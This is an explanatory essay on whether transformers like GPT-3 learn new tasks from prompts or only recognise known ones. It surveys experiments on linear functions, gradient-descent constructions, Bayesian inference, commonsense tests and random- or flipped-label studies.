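A nearest-neighbour method copies known answers, whereas learning a rule should also produce answers that appear nowhere in the prompt. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, tested this with numbers instead of words. They trained a transformer of GPT-2's design from scratch, with 9.5 million weights. Each prompt was a series of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear function:

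y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the function multiplies each number by its own coefficient and adds the results. The training program drew new random coefficients for every prompt, so the transformer could predict well only by inferring them from the examples. The outer loop of training minimised the average squared error of the transformer's predictions across these prompts.

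The researchers then tested the transformer on new functions. Its average error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The best possible method here is least squares, which finds the coefficients with the smallest total squared error and recovers the function perfectly once it has 20 examples. The transformer did nearly as well as least squares at every number of examples.

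Memorisation can't explain this. The transformer was trained on 32 million sets of coefficients, but even the closest match to a given test function would leave an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues limited training to 10,000 sets, the closest match would have left an error of about 0.5, yet the transformer was about as accurate as before. They also trained transformers on harder functions, including small neural networks and decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. On decision trees, the transformer beat two standard learning methods when given 100 examples.

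These experiments show that a transformer can learn a new function from its prompt without changing its weights. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) notes that least squares also takes in examples and returns predictions. The transformer is unusual because it acquired its method through training.

Akyürek and colleagues investigated which method transformers had learned in training. For functions of eight numbers, a 16-layer transformer's predictions closely matched those of least squares. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. Least squares by convention uses the set with the smallest values, and the transformer's predictions matched that set. When the researchers added random noise to the outputs, the predictions most closely matched ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large coefficients, with the penalty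 that is optimal in theory for that amount of noise.

The method also depended on the number of layers. Transformers with eight or more layers matched least squares, and those with two to four were closer to ridge regression. Single-layer transformers were closest to one step of gradient descent, although the match was loose.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained a small network, called a probe, to read the least-squares coefficients from the transformer's activations. On functions of four numbers, the probe could recover the coefficients from around the 12th layer, and an intermediate quantity, the sum of each input times its output, from around the seventh. One would expect this order if the transformer computes the coefficients from that sum, but a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, and the researchers called the evidence preliminary. If the transformer does compute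 the coefficients this way, its activations contain a small fitted model that exists only while the network processes the prompt, much as Gwern had described.

### One gradient step inside an attention layer

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a single attention layer can carry out a gradient step. The idea is easiest to follow with one coefficient. Suppose the hidden rule is y = 3x, the prompt gives the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the new input is 4. The correct answer is 12.

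Ordinary gradient descent starts with a guess for the coefficient, say w = 0, and measures the loss over the N examples:

L(w) = (1/2N) × Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

It then moves w against the gradient by a step of size η:

Δw = −(η/N) × Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

With η = 0.2 and N = 2, Δw = −0.1 × [(0 − 3) × 1 + (0 − 6) × 2] = 1.5. The coefficient rises from 0 to 1.5, so the prediction for x = 4 is 6, half the correct answer of 12.

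An attention layer can get the same result without storing a coefficient. Because w starts at 0, the prediction after one step simplifies to

Δw × x = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

This has the form of attention. The new input x is the query, each example's input xᵢ is a key, and its output yᵢ is the information to copy. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get scores of 4 and 8, weights the outputs 3 and 6 by these scores, and scales the total to get 0.1 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 6. Each further layer can take another step, so a second would bring the prediction to 9 and a third to 10.5.

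Von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether training would find the weights they had worked out by hand. They trained a single attention layer on random linear functions of ten numbers, and after a simple rescaling, the two sets of weights nearly matched. The trained layer also had the same error as a gradient step on inputs larger or smaller than those in training. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent and matched a faster variant that also transforms the inputs at each step.

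The layer in this construction is simpler than a real one because it leaves out softmax, which turns a standard head's scores into positive proportions that add up to one. Networks with softmax gave similar results but a looser match. The construction also puts an example's input and output in a single token, while ordinary text separates them. When given separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to combine each pair in its first layer and take one gradient step in its second.

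The first step of an induction head also copies information between neighbouring tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that an induction head could be a special case of learning by gradient descent. But they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, because they had tested small networks on simple problems.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a relationship between prompts and weights that doesn't require simplified attention. They considered an attention layer followed by an MLP. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for a token x on its own, and A(C, x) its output when x follows a context C, such as a set of demonstrations. The MLP begins by multiplying this output by a matrix of weights W. Removing the context and changing the weights to W + ΔW gives exactly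 the same result if

ΔW = W[A(C, x) − A(x)]A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in A(x). The formula gives the smallest change that works.

With single numbers in place of vectors, suppose W = 5, A(x) = 2 and A(C, x) = 3. With the context, the MLP computes 5 × 3 = 15. The formula gives ΔW = 5 × 1 × 2/4 = 2.5, which raises the weight to 7.5, so without the context the MLP computes 7.5 × 2, which is also 15.

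This makes part of Gwern's idea precise, because a prompt has the same effect as a temporary set of new weights. The network never computes these weights, so Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit. The update also depends on x, so the formula gives a different set of weights for each token, whereas fine-tuning on the demonstrations would produce a single set for all later questions.

The equivalence holds for any prompt, and even for a network with random, untrained weights, so it doesn't by itself show that the model learns anything. Dherin and colleagues also rewrote the updates as a form of gradient descent, but they acknowledged that any series of additive changes can be written that way. Evidence of learning would have to show that the implicit updates improve performance on the task.

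In tests that again used linear functions, the implicit updates reduced a transformer's error as it received more examples, much as fine-tuning the MLP on those examples did. The two methods also changed the weights in similar directions. The researchers also calculated a single fixed update that approximated the context's effect on many different inputs. This update worked on new inputs too, and became more accurate as they used more inputs to calculate it, up to 100.

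### The gap between toy models and GPT-3

Garg, Akyürek and von Oswald and their colleagues trained transformers on the same kind of prompt that they later used for testing. GPT-3 was trained on ordinary text, only a small part of which consists of tidy lists of solved examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that the toy experiments therefore provide little evidence about real language models. Showing that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent does not show that pre-training on text produces such weights.

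They also compared the hand-built construction with LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights. At LLaMA's size, two of the construction's matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros, but far fewer of LLaMA's weights were close to zero. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out, only certain products of the matrices have to match their construction, so the individual matrices can contain many more non-zero weights.

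The order of the demonstrations raises a more serious problem. A gradient step that averages over all the examples gives the same result whatever their order. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied. Gradient methods that process examples one at a time also depend on order, but in these tests their sensitivity differed from that of prompting. Prompting and fine-tuning also changed the model's outputs in different ways across several datasets and numbers of demonstrations.

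These results suggest that in-context learning in language models is not exactly equivalent to ordinary gradient descent. The models could still be approximating gradient descent or using a different learning procedure, and Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. Their criticism of the training method applies less to induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues found in models trained on ordinary text.

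### In-context learning in a model trained on DNA

One way to close the gap is to test a large model that nobody trained on few-shot prompts, using tasks it is unlikely to have seen. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) did this in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* with Evo2, a model trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. The largest version has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Its training data contained no translations, sums or word puzzles, so it could not have recognised a task from human text.

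The researchers wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight binary digits into another, for example by reversing it or swapping every 0 and 1. For each prompt, they picked two of the four DNA letters at random to stand for 0 and 1, and a third to separate the examples. Evo2 then had to apply the rule to a string not in the examples.

Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of demonstrations doubled. With 128 demonstrations, the versions of Evo2 with 7 and 40 billion parameters got more than 40% of the answers exactly right. Always giving the most common output in the prompt did worse and didn't improve with more demonstrations. Qwen3, Alibaba's family of language models, showed a similar trend when the researchers replaced the DNA letters with random digits. Its 14-billion-parameter version reached about 35%.

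The rule that swaps every 0 and 1 is especially informative because it gives a different output for every input. The correct answer to a new string therefore never appears as an output in the prompt, and a model that copied the output of the most similar demonstration would always be wrong. Evo2 was right in five of eight attempts (62.5%). Eight attempts are too few for a precise estimate, but random guessing would succeed only about once in 256 attempts.

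Breslow and colleagues took their results as evidence of genuine task learning. They said the experiment offers little insight into the Bayesian account, on which a model uses the prompt to infer which familiar concept it is dealing with. DNA contains many repeated stretches, so Evo2's training may have included copying, and it did best at copying and local changes. It is harder to see where its training would have included some of the other rules, such as one that swaps every digit and then sets the first half of the string to zero. Evo2 got seven out of eight attempts right on that rule.

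The experiment makes it more plausible that GPT-3 could learn simple rules from a prompt, since neither Evo2 nor Qwen3 needed special training to do so. But accuracy was low for rules that depended on many digits. The largest versions of both models scored only about 20% when all eight digits affected the output.

The comparison between the two models is less reliable, because the format probably favoured Evo2. Long sequences of a few repeated letters are normal in DNA but rare in ordinary text. When the rule was to leave a string unchanged, Qwen3 got only one of eight attempts right, even with 128 demonstrations. Qwen3 models did this task easily when the researchers used a more familiar layout, with arrows and line breaks between the examples.

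## The case that the examples only point to known tasks or patterns

People who doubt that GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompts have made two different claims. The first, task recognition, is that GPT-3 has real skills from training and the demonstrations only show which skill to use. The second, pattern completion, is that GPT-3 does not understand the task and just continues surface patterns from its training text. Only the first claim credits GPT-3 with being able to translate or add, so evidence for one claim can count against the other.

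### The fifty-examples argument

The GPT-3 paper's arithmetic prompts, with 50 solved sums each, led to an early argument about whether the model was recognising a known task. nostalgebraist reasoned that if GPT-3 had not memorised the answers, it might either have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text or have a general ability to work out the rules of any formal system from examples. In the second case, it could also handle "fake arithmetics", in which the plus sign means something else.

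Neither possibility fits the paper's account well. If GPT-3 knows only ordinary addition, the plus sign can have only one meaning for it, so it doesn't need 50 examples. If it works out the rule from the examples, then the examples matter, but a program trained on text is a general reasoner. nostalgebraist called this possibility "wild" and saw little reason to expect it of a language model.

nostalgebraist guessed that Brown and colleagues had something in between in mind, where training teaches the model how to add and the examples tell it to add now. But anyone who can add should get that message from an example or two. By the 50th, the only rules left to exclude are bizarre ones, such as ordinary addition in which "52" secretly means 37.

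Rohin Shah also asked in his newsletter why one example of addition wasn't enough. He noted that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given score, and inferred that some kind of general reasoning gets stronger with size. But a larger model that was simply better at adding would also need fewer examples.

Several commenters on nostalgebraist's post accepted that GPT-3 was a general reasoner. One argued that this was the simplest single explanation for its success with sums, analogies and made-up words. nostalgebraist replied that analogies and made-up words involve language, so they reveal little about abstract systems, although the word scrambles might. Another commenter thought the jump in arithmetic scores from zero-shot to few-shot made general reasoning almost certain, because the weights had not changed. That doesn't follow, because examples can also bring out a skill the model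 already has, as GPT-J's addition scores later showed.

nostalgebraist proposed comparing GPT-3's scores on real and fake arithmetic. A commenter suggested a format with an invented operation, "@", and examples such as 3@7 = 8. Success would be good evidence of general reasoning, but failure would be harder to interpret. As another commenter pointed out, many people also fail to work out an unfamiliar operation from a few examples, which is why IQ tests include such questions.

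### Translation without examples

If examples only identify the task, a good enough label should work just as well. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested this on French-to-English translation. Their simplest prompt has only the names of the two languages, with colons:

```
French: Le chien dort.
English:
```

Reynolds and McDonell used two models that OpenAI offered online, Babbage and the larger Curie. OpenAI had not published their sizes, but Reynolds and McDonell assumed they were the GPT-3 models with 6.7 and 13 billion weights. They also reran the GPT-3 paper's prompts. Scores are in BLEU.

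| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper's format, published scores | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| GPT-3 paper's format, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| "Masterful translator" | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With no examples, the colon prompt scored 33.3 on Curie, while the paper's format scored 27.9 with ten examples. The last prompt in the table includes the words "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase". It did nearly as well as the colon prompt on Curie, and on Babbage it scored highest of the rerun and new prompts.

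Reynolds and McDonell concluded that the examples mainly help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned. The Curie scores support this. Ten examples added 9.2 points in the GPT-3 paper's format but only 0.1 in the colon format. The examples seem to have provided the same information as the words "French" and "English", so they helped little once those words were in the prompt.

A single example in the colon format lowered Curie's score from 33.3 to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell looked at the translations and found that the model often treated the example as an earlier part of the same story, so the example's content affected the answer. They called this semantic contamination. More examples make it clearer that the sentences are unrelated.

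The experiment has several limits. It covers only one task, which the researchers attribute to limited time and money. On Babbage, the colon prompt without examples scored 23.5, slightly below the 25.1 that the paper's format scored with ten examples. The published 64-shot score of 38.3 is also higher than any score they got from Curie. They could not run 64 examples, so they don't know whether the gap comes from the extra examples or a difference in setup. The setup could explain much of the gap, because their rerun of the paper's one-shot prompt scored 7.3 points below the published figure.

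Translation is also an easy case for task recognition, since the skill clearly comes from training. The result shows that examples can work as a label for a task the model already knows, but it doesn't rule out that they sometimes do more. Reynolds and McDonell themselves recommended examples for tasks that need an unusual format or are hard to describe.

### Task recognition as Bayesian inference

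*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea of locating a task into a mathematical theory. The theory starts from the fact that documents tend to be consistent. A short biography typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it can identify the text as a biography. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that shapes a document its "concept". In training, the model learns to infer the concept from the text so far.

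A few-shot prompt can make use of the same ability. In their example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then continues "Marie Curie was". Her name alone could lead to "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw". The two earlier lines make a nationality much more likely, and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The theory expresses this as

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

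The integral averages the output predictions under each concept, weighted by the probability of that concept given the prompt. Demonstrations work by shifting these weights. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration multiplies the odds of the right concept by how many times more likely the demonstration is under that concept than under the alternatives.

Suppose the right task has a probability of 1% before any demonstrations, and each demonstration is ten times as likely if this is the task as if it is not. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become 10 to 99, 100 to 99 and 1,000 to 99 after one, two and three demonstrations. Suppose also that the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% if this is the task and 5% if it is not. The last column is the average of those two figures, weighted by the probability that this is the task.

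| Demonstrations | Probability of the right task | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 9% | 13% |
| 2 | 50% | 48% |
| 3 | 91% | 82% |
| 4 | 99% | 89% |

The model's skill at the task is 90% in every row, yet the output improves from 6% to 89%. An in-context learning curve can therefore be steep even when the model doesn't learn the task. No number of demonstrations can raise the last column above 90%, which matches GPT-3's failure on reversed words.

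### What the theory assumes about training data

Xie and colleagues assume that each training document comes from a single concept, drawn at random. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between hidden states and produces a token from each. They also assume that the language model has learned the distribution of training documents perfectly, and that the concept behind the prompt is one of those in the training data. Because of the last assumption, the theory describes how a model could recognise a known task but doesn't test whether it can learn an unknown one.

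The main difficulty in the proof is that few-shot prompts look odd compared with ordinary documents. A biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between demonstrations provide misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough demonstrations the model's predictions become as accurate as possible anyway, provided that for every wrong concept θ

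Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Here θ* is the right concept, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Its sum over a demonstration's tokens is the average evidence that one demonstration provides against θ. The terms on the right limit how far the start of each demonstration and the separator before it can mislead. In the worked example, a demonstration that is ten times more likely under the right task provides log 10, or about 2.3, units of evidence. The proof would apply if the start and separator could mislead by at most 1 unit, but not if they could mislead by 3.

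When some concepts are too similar to meet this condition, the error still falls as each demonstration gets longer. This means that both the inputs and the labels provide evidence about the task. Even demonstrations with wrong labels might therefore help, and researchers later tested this prediction directly.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset called GINC from a mixture of hidden Markov models. They trained transformers on it, along with LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads. Both could do in-context learning, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. When the researchers removed the concepts from the training data, the ability disappeared. At least on such simple data, in-context learning depends on the structure of the training text and doesn't require induction heads.

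The trained networks also had some of GPT-3's quirks. Their accuracy varied with the order of the demonstrations, and in some settings they did better with no demonstrations, just as GPT-3 did better on LAMBADA with none than with one. Larger networks were also more accurate at in-context learning than smaller ones with the same prediction loss. The theory can't explain this result, because it deals only with the training data and assumes a perfect model of it.

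### A possible answer to the fifty-examples argument

Bayesian inference suggests one way a 50th example sum could still be informative to a model that can already add. Reynolds and McDonell point out that GPT-3 predicts how any of the people who might have written the text would continue it. Some of those people make mistakes, so the examples could be evidence of how reliable the writer is, even after the operation is clear.

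Suppose a careful writer gets 99.9% of sums right and a careless one gets 90%, and both are equally likely at first. A correct sum is only 1.11 times likelier to come from the careful writer. The probability that the writer is the careful one is therefore 53% after one correct sum, 74% after ten and 99.5% after 50. Because each sum is such weak evidence, it takes dozens to identify the careful writer with near certainty, even without any strange rule about 52 and 37.

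In this example, the probability that the next sum is right rises only from about 95% to almost 100% between the first demonstration and the 50th. GPT-3's accuracy on five-digit addition nearly tripled over the same range. Either doubt about the writer was much greater than in this example, or something else contributed to the gain. The GPT-3 paper's scores can't distinguish these possibilities.

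### Where recognition and learning overlap

A later post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the Bayesian theory and acknowledges that unfamiliar tasks are a problem for it. GPT-3 did almost perfectly on an invented task that labelled sports as animals and vegetables as sports. This task is unlikely to match any concept from its training. The post suggests that a concept could have several parts, such as a topic, a format and a general operation like swapping labels. A model could then identify a new combination of familiar parts.

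That reply is reasonable, but it makes recognition harder to tell apart from learning. With enough parts, a model could "recognise" a very large number of tasks that nobody had written down. In the earlier experiments on linear functions, if every set of coefficients counts as a concept, then working out a new function from its examples is also Bayesian inference. Akyürek and colleagues' transformers did roughly this when they matched ridge regression with the best penalty for the noise. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes other transformers that imitated a Bayesian predictor even on types of function absent from their training.

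Whether a model learns new tasks depends on which concepts it acquired in training, and nobody can list those for a model like GPT-3. Showing that the model's predictions are Bayesian would therefore not settle the question.

Language models may not be strictly Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) discusses evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model is given a series of coin tosses and assigns heads a probability of 70%. If it generates the next toss and then predicts again, its new predictions should still average 70%, because it has received no outside information. Language models' predictions can drift away from that average. This counts against an exact version of the theory, but a model could still identify tasks in a roughly Bayesian way.

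### Marcus and Davis's tests

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that GPT-3 completes patterns. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, August 2020), they wrote that it learns "correlations between words, and nothing more" and described its method as a massive act of cutting and pasting, which stitches together variations on text it has seen.

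Marcus and Davis's best-known example is a story in which someone absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. The person has a cold and can't smell anything, but is very thirsty and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." They thought it did so because similar words often follow phrases like "So you drink it" in its training text. Someone who understood the story would consider whether the mixture was dangerous.

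OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests for them. They published all 157 results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless".

One reason was how they had chosen the prompts. They designed them to be hard and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that used a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game answered sensibly and did not record how many there were. GPT-3 itself then handled 45% of the remaining prompts correctly, which Gwern described as solving half of the failures. According to Gwern, the game's model had probably received further training on adventure stories, and the first reply to a custom prompt came from GPT-2. AI Dungeon was therefore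 a poor guide to what GPT-3 could do.

The sampling settings also affected the results. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once at a temperature of 0, which always picks the most probable next token, and once at 0.7, which allows some random variation. In one test, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. At temperature 0, GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half with a table saw. At 0.7, it was to take the table apart, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success. In another test, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 gave a sensible continuation at temperature 0, but at 0.7 the text drifted to the Cremation Association of North America. The magazine article included only the failures from these two tests, but it linked to the full list.

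These prompts had no solved examples, so the tests don't directly measure the effect of demonstrations. They are relevant because examples can only point to a skill the model already has, and the results show that GPT-3 was unreliable at commonsense reasoning. The results don't give a failure rate for ordinary prompts, because the selection of prompts favoured failures.

### Retests on later models

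In his 2022 post *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the published failures on a newer version of GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6. It also answered between five and seven of nine earlier prompts correctly, all of which GPT-2 had failed. Alexander argued that critics kept presenting failures as proof that a model lacked real intelligence, only for the next model to get the same prompts right.

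Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting a model only on prompts it failed can show improvement but not decline. Some apparent progress would also occur by chance. If a model's answers vary at random and it gets each prompt right half the time, it will solve about half of its past failures on a second try without having improved.

They therefore reran almost the whole set, 80 prompts, and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, but with 80 prompts, a 5-point difference could easily be luck. The new version gave fewer absurd answers, but it failed some prompts that the earlier one had answered correctly. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 had answered "seven" in 2020, and the later version answered "5".

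The grading was strict and partly a matter of judgement. Davis and Marcus marked the new version's answer as flawed when it said that the grape juice mixture wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine. The new version also failed one of the soup problems because it sensibly suggested that the diner ask for a spoon, but then mentioned a fork or straw as alternatives.

Well-known prompts are also less useful as tests because developers can train on them. *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, raised this suspicion about OpenAI after a question that had once produced varied nonsense began to get the same sensible answer every time. In his earlier retest of the GPT-2 failures, Alexander checked for this by also trying similar questions of his own, and he found no sign that OpenAI had added the answers by hand.

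In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus granted that newer versions were more likely to get any given example right, but did not accept that this answered the criticism. Alexander likewise said his own results didn't prove Marcus wrong, noting that a developer could fix each fault in a simple chatbot without giving it anything like human intelligence.

nostalgebraist made a more specific prediction in *larger language models may disappoint you*. Larger models would be useful, but they would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and they would remain comparatively weak at abstract reasoning. This forecast has failed, since language models are now very strong at mathematics and other abstract reasoning. Their success doesn't settle what GPT-3 was doing in 2020, because later models have had other kinds of training as well as greater size.

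### Telling pattern completion from skill

One way to test whether a model understands a story or only follows its surface pattern is to keep the wording the same and change only the fact that should decide the outcome. The continuation should change with that fact if the model understands the situation, and stay much the same if it is following the pattern. Marcus and Davis happened to run a small set of tests like this when they used the cranberry juice story with four different substances.

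| Added to the juice | 2020, temperature 0 | 2020, temperature 0.7 | 2022, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | In the hospital | Tastes fine | Tastes bleach and spits it out |
| Suntan lotion | In the hospital | Tastes odd | No effect, barring an allergy |
| Lubricant | In the hospital | First sip is fine | Gags and spits it out |
| Grape juice | Dead | Tastes odd, and a brother looks alarmed | Probably fine |

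In 2020, the outcome had little to do with the substance. At temperature 0 the drinker came to harm every time. Marcus and Davis counted the first three answers as successes, but the fourth makes them less impressive, because a model that predicted harm for any drink in this story would also have got those three right. Together, the four answers support the pattern-completion view better than the grape juice answer does on its own. By 2022, the continuations distinguished bleach and lubricant from grape juice, although the one for suntan lotion was still wrong. A single story with one answer per setting is very little evidence, but the same method would work with thousands of new stories.

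GPT-3's success at three-digit addition is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because copying whole sums from its training data can't explain it. GPT-3 must have combined what it had learned in a way that usually gave the right result, whether or not that counts as understanding addition.

The made-up words are another possible test of whether the examples only point to known tasks or patterns. nostalgebraist thought GPT-3's sentence about "farduddles" was among the paper's most remarkable results, and noted that Marcus had focused on this kind of ability when criticising GPT-2. Using a new word correctly requires more than repeating phrases that contain it, but the test was too small to settle the question.

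Marcus and Davis reported that GPT-3 solved the grape juice problem when the prompt first explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are not, then offered "dangerous" and "safe" as options. They did not count this as evidence of skill, because nobody can know in advance which wording will work. One correct choice between two options is also weak evidence, since a guess would be right half the time. Gwern disagreed with Marcus and Davis, holding that what matters is whether any prompt works.

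The objection about wording implies a test that Marcus and Davis could accept, which is to fix the wording in advance and see whether the model reliably answers many new questions. Their broader claim is harder to test. In their MIT Technology Review article, they accept that GPT-3 can pick up links between words that fit the idea of grape juice as a drink, but deny that it ever concludes that grape juice is a drink. On this view, any correct answer could come from word correlations, so no score would demonstrate understanding.

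## Experiments that separate learning from recognition

When GPT-3 labelled a review correctly after a prompt containing correctly labelled reviews, it could have learned what the labels meant from the prompt or earlier, during training. Researchers distinguish these possibilities by changing which output goes with which input in the demonstrations. A model that learns the pairing from the prompt should change its answers to match, while a model that only recognizes a familiar task should keep giving the usual ones.

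The table shows four versions of a prompt with invented film reviews. The new review to label is "Dull from start to finish", and the last two rows give the expected answer under each account.

| Text | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| I left after an hour | negative | negative | positive | bar |
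| The cast is superb | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| The plot makes no sense | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| Answer if the model only recognises the task | negative | negative | negative | a guess |
| Answer if the model learns the link | negative | a guess | positive | bar |

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, expressed pure recognition as an equation:

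p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, x_K}, {y₁, …, y_K})

On the right-hand side, the inputs and the labels are two separate collections, so changing which label goes with which input has no effect. Given film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", the model identifies the task as sentiment classification and performs it using what it learned in training.

These tests can show that a model uses the link between inputs and labels, but they reveal less about how it does so. A model that copies the label of the most similar demonstration, as some induction heads do, would also answer "positive" to the flipped prompt. On the Bayesian account, sorting reviews with swapped labels might also count as a familiar concept.

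### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tried random labels on 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice. They tested six models, from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights up to GPT-3, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. They ran GPT-3 on only six of the datasets because of the cost.

Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, so most of the benefit of demonstrations remained. Adding demonstrations beyond eight hardly raised scores with either correct or random labels.

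When a task has two labels, a random label is right half the time, so Min and colleagues also ran prompts in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J kept 97% of its gain from correct demonstrations. In classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

Other changes lowered the score more. Replacing the demonstration texts with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. If the prompt contained only texts or only labels, the score was usually no better than with no demonstrations. Demonstrations therefore seem to help by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels are available and that a label follows each text.

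One of the six models, MetaICL, was a copy of GPT-2 that researchers had trained further on in-context learning. Random labels lowered its score by less than a point, even though this training might have been expected to make it depend on the labels the most. Min and colleagues suggested that the training had led it to rely on the simplest clues, such as the format, and to ignore the rest.

They concluded that if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt. If it also includes adapting to the format and the available labels, the models did learn. They also warned that averages can hide exceptions, such as GPT-J's loss of almost 14 points on a financial news dataset. Invented tasks with simpler inputs might also depend more on correct labels.

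### Flipped and meaningless labels

Frieda Rong had described tasks of that kind on the Stanford AI Lab's blog in 2021, including the one that labelled sports as animals. Rong also replaced category names with punctuation marks and similar characters. GPT-3 cannot have learned these labels in training, although it had already learned that golf and football belong together.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested this on a larger scale. They flipped a growing share of the labels on six two-label tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and RTE. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per label. They tested models from OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex (for computer code) families and from Google's PaLM family, which has up to 540 billion weights. They also tested Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM.

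They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows flipped demonstrations should do worse than guessing. If it gets 90% right with correct labels and then swaps every answer, it will score 10%.

With all the labels flipped, the score of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so 77.5% of its answers followed the flipped labels. Each score is an average over about 600 test items, so chance would typically move it by only about 2 points. The smaller models mostly stayed at or above 50%. GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 50%, so the flipped labels clearly affected it but did not get it to swap its answers.

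Wei and colleagues concluded that models gain the ability to override what they learned in training as they get larger. The OpenAI results support this only weakly, because the company had not published its later models' sizes or exact training methods. PaLM is a better test because its three sizes were trained on the same data. Its score fell as low as 31%.

Meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" are easier because they don't contradict what a model learned in training. Still, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when such labels replaced ordinary ones. On RTE, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did no better than guessing, while the 540-billion-weight model did much better. Larger models also gained more from extra demonstrations.

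The researchers then removed familiar categories. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and its label depended on which side of a hidden threshold it fell. The largest Codex model scored 19 points above chance, and the smaller ones scored no more than 9 points above it. This is better evidence of learning than the sentiment results, because recognising a topic can't help with a list of random numbers. The ability was also much weaker without a familiar topic.

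Further training can change how much a model relies on the examples in the prompt and how much on the usual meanings of the labels. With meaningless labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points, so instruction tuning had made it better at using the link between inputs and labels. But no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance when all the labels were flipped, so instruction tuning had apparently increased the models' reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more.

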